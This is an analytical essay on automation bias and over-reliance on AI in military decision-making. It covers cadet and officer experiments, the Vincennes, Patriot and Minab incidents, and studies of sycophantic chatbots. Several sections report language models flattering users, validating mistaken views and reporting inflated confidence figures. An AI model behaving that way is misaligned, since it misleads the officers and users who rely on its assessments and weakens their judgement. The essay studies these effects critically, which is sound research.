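The study defined automation bias as switching to a wrong answer on an AI adviser's recommendation, and counted it only in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice. Cadets did this in 3.9% of the trials analysed and civilians in 9.0%. Those trials include ones where the advice was right, so automation bias could not occur. The table instead divides each count by the number of trials in which that outcome could occur, assuming that half the advice was wrong, as the random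 assignment implies.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of trials with right advice | about 89% | about 90% |

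Kahn and colleagues also used a regression on only the trials with wrong advice to estimate how often people would follow it. The estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These figures are about twice the headline rates because the denominator is about half as large. They better indicate the danger, since commanders want to know how often their staff will follow an aid when it is wrong. The estimate for cadets is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%, because cadets made so few errors.

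Even the 8.3% figure includes cases in which the participant had already made the same mistake and had nothing to change. If the practice scores are a fair guide to first answers, cadets were right at first about 77% of the time and civilians about 52%. When given wrong advice, cadets who started with a correct answer would then have abandoned it about one time in ten, and civilians about one time in three. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that the headline figures understate the cadets' advantage.

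The figures for algorithm aversion are less informative. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that cadets were no less averse to algorithms. But that would be about 90% of the trials in which the advice was right, which is implausible. The count must include people who answered correctly from the start and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the aid from confidence in one's first answer. The measure is therefore weak evidence of how often either group disregarded good advice.

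### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their regression offers little support for the AI part of this explanation. Cadets scored higher on the index of AI background, 0.41 against 0.25, but a higher score did not predict less automation bias once the regression controlled for group.

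Many of the civilians may simply have been guessing, which would have given them little reason to defend their first answers. In the practice rounds, which had clear pictures and no time limit, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Many of them may not have understood the task or may not have been trying. The cadets' advantage remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill and effort.

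The groups also differed in nationality and sex. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the civilians. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to accept because chatbots came into general use between the two surveys and could have changed how young people treat advice from an AI.

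### Trusting a label

Kahn and colleagues see further evidence of good calibration in how cadets responded to the adviser's description. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing. Civilians switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high, without explaining why, but there too the cadets switched less.)

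The researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the "extensively tested" adviser and the one still in testing were each right half the time. Participants could not have known this, and it was reasonable for the cadets to give more weight to an aid they had been told was extensively tested. But their confidence followed a description that was unrelated to accuracy, so it is not evidence of good calibration.

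The same responsiveness would help officers when their information about an aid is true but mislead them when it is false. For example, a headquarters might tell its staff that a model has been extensively tested when a contractor replaced the tested model last month. Officers who respond to labels as the cadets did would trust the new model too much, while those who respond as the civilians did would be unaffected. An inflated confidence percentage, such as those GPT-5.6-sol gave in Sánchez's test, might have the same effect, but no experiment has yet tested cadets with one.

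A label is also a poor guide because it leaves out the number an officer needs. If he is right with probability *p* and the aid is independently right with probability *q*, then on a two-way question:

P(aid right | they disagree) = *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

This exceeds one half only when *q* is greater than *p*. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should defer to an aid that is right 90% of the time and overrule one that is right 70% of the time, even though the label "extensively tested" could be true of both aids.

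The adviser in the experiment was right only half the time, so the best policy was never to switch. A cadet who stubbornly ignored every recommendation would have been scored as free of automation bias. The cadets switched less often whether the adviser was a human or an AI, so some of their advantage could come from a general reluctance to change their minds.

Subtracting the counts in the table suggests that cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one about 20 times, while civilians switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one about 143 times. The cadets seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to think again, so stubbornness is probably not the whole explanation. The numbers are small, and the estimates assume that exactly half of the advice was right.

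The task also differed from staff work with a language model. Cadets in their early twenties identified aircraft for about 12 minutes with nothing at stake, whereas a serving commander may have months of experience with a system and much to lose. The adviser gave one-word verdicts without supporting arguments. It always gave advice except in the control condition, where participants could not change their answers, so the study could not measure omission errors. Because the researchers counted changed answers, they would have recorded no harm from an adviser that agreed with a participant's mistake.

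### Israeli personnel and decisions to strike

The largest study of serving personnel suggests that they trust machines too little. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of an AI decision support system for targeting. They found no evidence of automation bias. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", above all when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the system, but that this gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

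These results are evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But approving fewer strikes is a fault only if the rejected strikes were justified. If human intelligence officers are better than software at judging who is inside a building, it is appropriate to trust them more. The comparison also does not test whether people trust the machine too much, since they could be more sceptical of it than of a colleague and still believe it too often.

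The effect of detail is similarly ambiguous. Shereshevsky and his colleagues think people evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully when it has features that explain them. The extra information would help if it let participants tell good recommendations from bad ones, but a higher approval rate alone does not show that it did. A language model may also invent the details that lead an officer to approve its recommendation.

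People can also consider a survey scenario more carefully than the fiftieth recommendation of a shift. A passage from the paper, quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, mentions reports from Gaza that operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that such early reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the decisive choice before any operator saw a target. An operator who follows an order to accept recommendations above a certain score may show no automation bias of his own, even if the commander set the threshold too low. Experiments on individuals cannot detect that kind of over-reliance.

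### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has surveyed more senior officers about their trust in AI, but did not test their decisions. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a major war. The descriptions varied at random in nine attributes, such as the technology's precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. The officers then rated their trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* gives the sample size as nearly 100 officers, and Lushenko notes there that the sample does not represent the US military as a whole.

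Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths affected trust the most, and it fell to 0.47 when deaths were at their highest level. This agrees with the Israeli finding that personnel were most reluctant to rely on a machine when a strike could kill many civilians.

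The officers' preferences seem sensible, but the survey gave them each system's precision as a fact. In a headquarters, that figure would come from a contractor or a test report, and if it were wrong, an officer who trusts precise systems could rely on an imprecise one. The survey is also weak evidence of how the officers would act. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve the use of AI that they do not trust. An officer who expresses doubts in a questionnaire might still accept a model's target list if a general needed it within ten minutes.

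Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. These cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This seems to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets. The two groups had different training, but it may matter more that Lushenko's cadets gave opinions about a hypothetical weapon, while the West Point cadets were tested on a task.

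### Training, accountability and interface design

If training explains the West Point result, armed forces could extend it to everyone who uses such systems. Experiments that did vary training found limited benefits. In one, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained some participants specifically about automation bias and the errors it causes, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a trained person can question a wrong recommendation but has no signal to check for a missing alert. A staff officer who has learned to doubt a model's claims may still not notice that its summary left out the line about civilian engineers.

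In the study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their decisions had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. The study is therefore weak evidence that requiring officers to sign each target nomination would make them more careful.

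*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, draws on the design of Airbus and Boeing aircraft to argue that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends standards for what users must understand about a system before they operate it. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that training and new procedures do not address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

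Most proposals for interfaces try to make people verify the output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to engage critically with an aid and check its output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, however, concludes that the measures tested so far, including those focused on verification, had achieved little. Its own experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors found both omission and commission errors, but correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would have led to many more of them.

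Checking is also harder in some tasks than in others. A cadet could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide in a few seconds. An officer who wants to verify a model's summary of 200 reports may have to read the reports, which is the work the model was supposed to save him. An interface that links each claim to its exact source passage would help him catch an invented intercept more quickly, but would not help him notice a passage the model had left out.

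Adding a second person may not reduce automation bias either. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong directives. Both members of each crew worked with the same automation. If a headquarters requires two officers to approve each target, they might catch more of the model's errors if one of them read the original reports before seeing its assessment, though the experiment did not test this.

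## Experiments with people advised by language models

The aids in the cockpit and aircraft experiments gave an alarm or a verdict. A language model can also argue for its verdict and pick up the user's opinion from the conversation. Researchers have begun to measure how these abilities affect decisions, mostly with paid civilian volunteers recruited online. The results should carry over to officers if the effects come from how people in general interpret advice, but less well if training, rank or high stakes change how officers interpret it.

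### Certainty after a flattering answer

Some of the largest effects come from experiments on personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either defended or blamed them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows the difference in average ratings between the sycophantic and critical replies.

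| Task | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live conversation, people also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 8% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply swayed them just as much. The software may therefore still influence an officer who says he distrusts it.

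These figures probably overstate the harm of replacing an ordinary model with a flattering one. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one chatbot in the live conversation to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the reverse. The gap of 1.04 points therefore combines the effects of flattery and condemnation. The researchers had no neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

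Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot and found much less effect on certainty. For three weeks, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, and no less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other party more. But in the three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. In a headquarters, that could lead to commission errors even if officers felt no surer.

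Sycophancy also affected whether people wanted to consult anyone else. In another experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed the problem enough, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An officer who felt the same way might not consult the analyst who has watched the compound for a week. However, the volunteers were discussing their private lives, and staff procedures may require the officer to ask the analyst anyway.

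Political questions resemble intelligence questions in that there are usually real facts on both sides for a model to select from. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and conversations with disagreeable ones did the opposite. One-sided facts caused the change in views, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds for military questions, removing compliments from a model's answers would not solve most of the problem. The effect could be smaller for officers, because an officer probably identifies less with his assessment of a building than a voter does with a political opinion.

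### Flattery and accuracy

Conviction is harmful only when it is misplaced, and none of these experiments could check for that because they had no correct answers to compare it with. Conlon and Schwardmann used some tasks that did have correct answers, such as working out a tax bill or updating a probability after new evidence. On these tasks, their sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised certainty by 0.14, compared with having no chatbot.

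A second version of the chatbot had instructions to help participants feel confident in their first leaning. It reduced errors less than the ordinary version did, though the difference was not always significant, and it raised participants' certainty more. The gain in accuracy would carry over to a headquarters only if the model had the relevant facts, as it did in the experiment, and the officer had about three minutes to discuss each question.

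Sycophancy was clearly harmful in a longer, more open-ended task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students new to machine learning each debugged two programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a chatbot that corrected misconceptions. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. When students voiced a misconception, 47.4% of exchanges with the sycophantic chatbot ended in unhelpful over-reliance, compared with 3% of those with the corrective one. The students also did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot.

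In debugging, as in staff work, an early mistake can misdirect an hour of effort. But the researchers had given the system the solutions, which it used to identify each student's misconceptions. A military model has no solutions to work from, so it could not correct an officer as reliably.

The two studies are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, while Bo and colleagues compared one with a well-informed critic. A headquarters needs the first comparison when deciding whether to use a model at all, and the second when it already has a model and is choosing how the model should behave.

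Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that large differences in a model's accuracy may not affect some kinds of work. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one unmodified and three given different instructions, on factual questions under repeated pressure. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others used one for feedback on emails. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails.

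With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest effects. Neither task had a factual answer that people could get wrong by trusting the model. The result may well apply to routine correspondence on GenAI.mil, but it is weak evidence about an officer who asks what a building is used for.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most users in the debugging study did not notice the sycophancy. Of the 24 students, 71% said they noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average the students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. But in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), when people were asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy, their ratings of the high- and low-sycophancy versions differed by more than two standard deviations. People can probably recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it but miss it when busy with a task, as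 an officer usually is.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a permanent banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but did not significantly change how right people thought they were or whether they wanted to repair the relationship.

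The results do not rule out a small benefit, since the confidence interval for participants' feeling of being in the right extended to a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations. Officers might also take a warning about a factual assessment more seriously than civilians took one about a quarrel. The experiment did not test Kwik's proposal to train users, which goes well beyond a banner. But if a headquarters checked its banner by asking officers how much they trusted the model, it could conclude that the warning had worked even if their decisions had not changed.

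User ratings are also a poor way to choose a model. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the unmodified model. But people don't always prefer agreement. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, trust did not rise steadily with the amount of validation, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid participants for good decisions, which may have made them value information over support. Officers who soon learn whether they were right could develop the same preference, but intelligence officers often don't find out whether they were right.

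### The confidence that readers infer

Readers can be too confident in a model's conclusions even when its internal probabilities are fairly accurate, because they see only its prose. Suppose a model writes ten site assessments and internally gives five of its conclusions a 90% probability and the other five 50%. If those probabilities are accurate, about seven of the ten conclusions will be correct. If all ten assessments are equally fluent, an officer might put 85% confidence in each. He would be 15 percentage points too confident on average, and he would not know which five to check first.

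In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge the accuracy of language models' answers. In their experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The study measured a calibration gap, which is the difference between participants' confidence and the model's, and a discrimination gap, which is how much worse participants were than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

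The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how much uncertainty they expressed. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that an answer with a low probability began with an expression of doubt. This remedy depends on how accurate those probabilities are. A system that based its wording on inflated figures, like those GPT-5.6-sol gave in Sánchez's test, would pass the overconfidence on to the reader.

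Most participants knew little about the subjects and had to judge the answers largely by how they were written. A commander who sees only the model's summary is in much the same position, unlike an analyst who has read the reports. A staff format that requires a full page for every assessment could make weak ones look stronger than they are.

Showing people the model's uncertainty has had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty display, while the others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word. The shading made people agree with the model more often. Both kinds of percentage lowered people's confidence in their own answers without increasing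 agreement, and the percentages for each step also reduced web searches and other outside checks. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The drop in checking is a particular concern for the military because an interface that puts a percentage beside each claim about the compound might lead an officer to study the percentages instead of opening the original reports. This would apply where opening the reports is optional and takes effort, as was true of outside checking in the experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used uncertainty estimates of ordinary quality, which are often too low when a model is wrong, so better estimates might have helped more.

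Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and others, in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on a model's wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." did. Staff papers tend to be impersonal, so a military template might lose some of the benefit. The phrase is also useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because otherwise it gives officers no more reason to reject the wrong answers than the right ones.

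### Whether expertise protects

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the effects of sycophancy remained after the researchers controlled for familiarity with AI. In one experiment, people with more positive attitudes to AI were more easily convinced that they were in the right. In another, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. That could matter for officially approved software, which users may see as objective. More encouragingly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning after talking to the chatbot. They may have learned to discount its flattery, or they may have differed from other participants in some other way.

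The debugging study recruited novices, and the experiments on expressed confidence used questions that most participants could not have answered alone, so these results may overstate the danger to an analyst trained in the subject. But long experience gave radiologists only partial protection in the mammogram experiment described earlier, which did not use a conversational model.

Those radiologists could look at the mammogram itself, but an analyst who reads only a model's summary cannot apply his expertise to a report that the summary left out. Experts may also be more exposed to sycophancy, because they are more likely to have a view already and to put it in the prompt.

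### Judging first, opposing cases and second models

There are strong theoretical reasons to write down a judgement before consulting a model, but the experiments described here do not measure the benefit of doing so. All of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated a leaning first, including those who then had no chatbot, so there was no comparison group that skipped this step. The standard opening message also told the chatbot the participant's leaning, so its advice was not independent of it.

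Committing to an answer first could also make an officer too stubborn. In the earlier example, the officer and the independent aid disagree on 38 questions in 100, and he gets 80 right if he always accepts the aid's answer. If writing his view down makes him defend it in half of the disagreements, he rejects 12 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, and his score falls to 75, no better than with the aid that echoed him half the time.

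Experimental evidence gives some support for asking a model to challenge the user. In the number puzzle used by Batista and Griffiths, 14.1% of people found the rule when the chatbot gave examples that contradicted their current guess. This was more than twice the rate for the unmodified chatbot, but only about half the rate for random examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. The sequence 2-8-14 contradicts the guess "increases by 2" but fits "increases in equal steps", so a person can replace one wrong guess with another. An officer might likewise learn more by asking for every report on the compound than by asking only for those that contradict him.

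Dropout was uneven in these results, as 16.1% of people in the random condition gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Counting all the missing people as failures would still leave the random condition with a success rate of roughly 25%. A more serious limitation for military use is that the chatbot that contradicted people was instructed to give only examples that fitted the true rule. A model in a headquarters isn't given the right answer about the compound, so some of its objections will be wrong.

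Models that challenge users can also reduce their confidence and trust. In Naveed and Fain's study, people who discussed policy with the accuracy-first chatbot were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who used the unmodified model. In the political experiments, people saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and sycophantic ones as unbiased. If a staff has a model criticize every plan, officers will probably lose some confidence in good plans as well as bad ones, and may eventually ignore the criticism.

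Consulting a second model is still only a recommendation in this literature. Okumura suggests having one system make proposals and another check their causal claims, but tested only the models, not people using them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The topics were personal, but officers free to follow either of two models could also choose the more sycophantic one. A staff could prevent this by deciding in advance what to do when the models disagree, such as having someone read the original reports.

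Each of these procedures takes time. The conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's study lasted three minutes on average, so asking a second model about 40 sites would take another two hours at that rate.

### Loss of judgement over time

Military leaders have begun to worry that officers who rely on language models will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, as saying that if you use AI more, you "will use your brain in a different way". The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring the effects on its users or taking steps to keep them sharp. A former senior official suggested that the rush to deploy the models might explain this.

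The research that the article cites is weak evidence of lasting decline. The article describes a Wharton study in which people using language models checked the results less and less, and followed the model even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender", but checking less while a model is available is different from being unable to judge without it. The article also cites Batista and Griffiths, whose experiment used a five-minute puzzle and so cannot show a loss of skill.

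Ibrahim and colleagues ran their study for three weeks, long enough to show some gradual changes, but they did not test whether people's judgement got worse. An armed force could test this by having officers assess closed cases without a model, giving only some of them access to one for several months, and then retesting everyone without it. The Pentagon could easily recruit participants from GenAI.mil's regular users, but it might struggle to find officers willing to go without the model.

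## The operational record: Vincennes, Patriot and Minab

Unlike the experiments described so far, accidents show how crews and staffs use automated systems when lives are at stake. They cannot show how often reliance goes wrong, because nobody opens an inquiry when an operator overrules a bad recommendation and no accident follows. Three American cases come up repeatedly: an airliner shot down in 1988, two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003 and a school hit in 2026. Only the school strike involved a platform that contained a language model.

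### USS Vincennes, 1988

During the Iran–Iraq war, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. According to CSET, Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. But the crew reported a descending military aircraft, and the ship fired.

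CSET treats the Vincennes shootdown as a case of bias against automation, which amounts to algorithm aversion. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites it as a case of automation bias. In that account, Aegis mislabelled the airliner with the icon of an Iranian fighter jet, and the crew believed the icon despite contrary data, such as the fact that a fighter is half the size of a passenger plane.

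The two accounts of what Aegis displayed conflict unless a person put the icon there, which is conjecture. Aegis lets sailors manually assign an identity to a radar track based on its location, speed and radio signals, and several sailors normally take part. If one of them had entered the wrong identity, the others would have seen a colleague's guess displayed as machine output.

Even in CSET's account, algorithm aversion is a poor description of the crew's behavior. A person has to notice advice to reject it, and CSET writes that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". Sailors who distrusted Aegis would probably have disputed its altitude readings, but the crew reported a descent, apparently believing they had read it from the system.

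The crew's expectation of an attack, combined with stress, fits the facts better. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier. An example with invented numbers shows how a strong expectation can outweigh good data. If the crew thought any approaching aircraft was 80% likely to be an attacker, and that a climbing track was four times as likely to come from an airliner as from an attacking fighter, they should still have put the chance of an attack at 50% after correctly reading that the aircraft was climbing. The real crew also got the altitude wrong, so their expectation may have affected what they saw as well as what they concluded.

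The American investigative report, which Crootof quotes, called the shootdown "a tragic and regrettable accident". Teaching sailors to trust Aegis more would address the problem if the crew distrusted the system, but it would do little if their expectations led them to misread the display while thinking they were reading it correctly. In that case, a sailor who read out the altitude without having heard the others' conclusion might have helped more.

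Aegis did not take the crew's fears as input, so its data stayed correct and analysts could later compare that data with the crew's reports. A sycophantic language model told that a fighter was diving at the ship might have produced an assessment that matched the crew's mistake, and the discrepancy would have been much harder to find.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

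*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the errors to the system's design. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recounts that engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a computer is more likely to misidentify what it tracks. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. After Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust that mode. Hawley argued for caution in 1992, without success. By 2002, according to CSET, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

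The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. CSET states that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified track. Hawley writes that the batteries were in automatic mode when they hit the F-18, so CSET is presumably describing the Tornado. If so, the operator made a commission error. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the operator had little chance to check the classification.

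The F-18 case had a different cause. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the heat of the moment. The director had lost track of what the system would do next. This was not automation bias, since nobody had decided to accept the computer's recommendation to fire.

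An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and says that in both cases the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. First, the friend-or-foe system, which identifies friendly aircraft by their coded replies to a coded radio query, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, air defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Only the third shortfall concerned reliance on automation. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

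The board's figures show why trust in the software was dangerous even though it rarely made mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and nine Iraqi missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. Hawley counts eleven engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. That is one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500 sorties, but 18% of all engagements. If Iraq had fired one missile instead of nine and the errors had stayed the same, two of the three engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. A language model that searches a town for command posts has the same problem, because very few of the buildings are command posts.

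It is harder to say whether the operators trusted Patriot more than its accuracy warranted. Trusting the computer every time would have been correct in nine of the eleven engagements, and a crew that ignored a real anti-radiation missile might have died. But the count omits every false track that an operator noticed and didn't fire on, so it doesn't measure how accurately the system classified tracks.

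The board recommended more operator oversight and control. These are not enough by themselves, because the crew of the Vincennes already had a great deal of control. After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of air defence at Fort Bliss asked Hawley's organisation how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who must approve every engagement still has to stay alert through those hours.

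### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m. (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and had begun calling parents to collect their children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

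The school was once part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated the two by 2016. Air Force Times reports that the school had a website and was active on social media. By 2018, images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to American officials cited in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on American press coverage.

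An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, describes that database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the entry, so the database still listed it as a military site.

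The military also seems to have had warnings that such entries were old. In Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence and approved the strikes. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared repeatedly in the platform staff used to develop targets. Both articles rely on CNN's anonymous sources, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

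The Maven Smart System then included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, according to Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats the claim. Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

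凤凰网 reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If the staff did rely on Maven in this way, they made an omission error, taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the record was sound.

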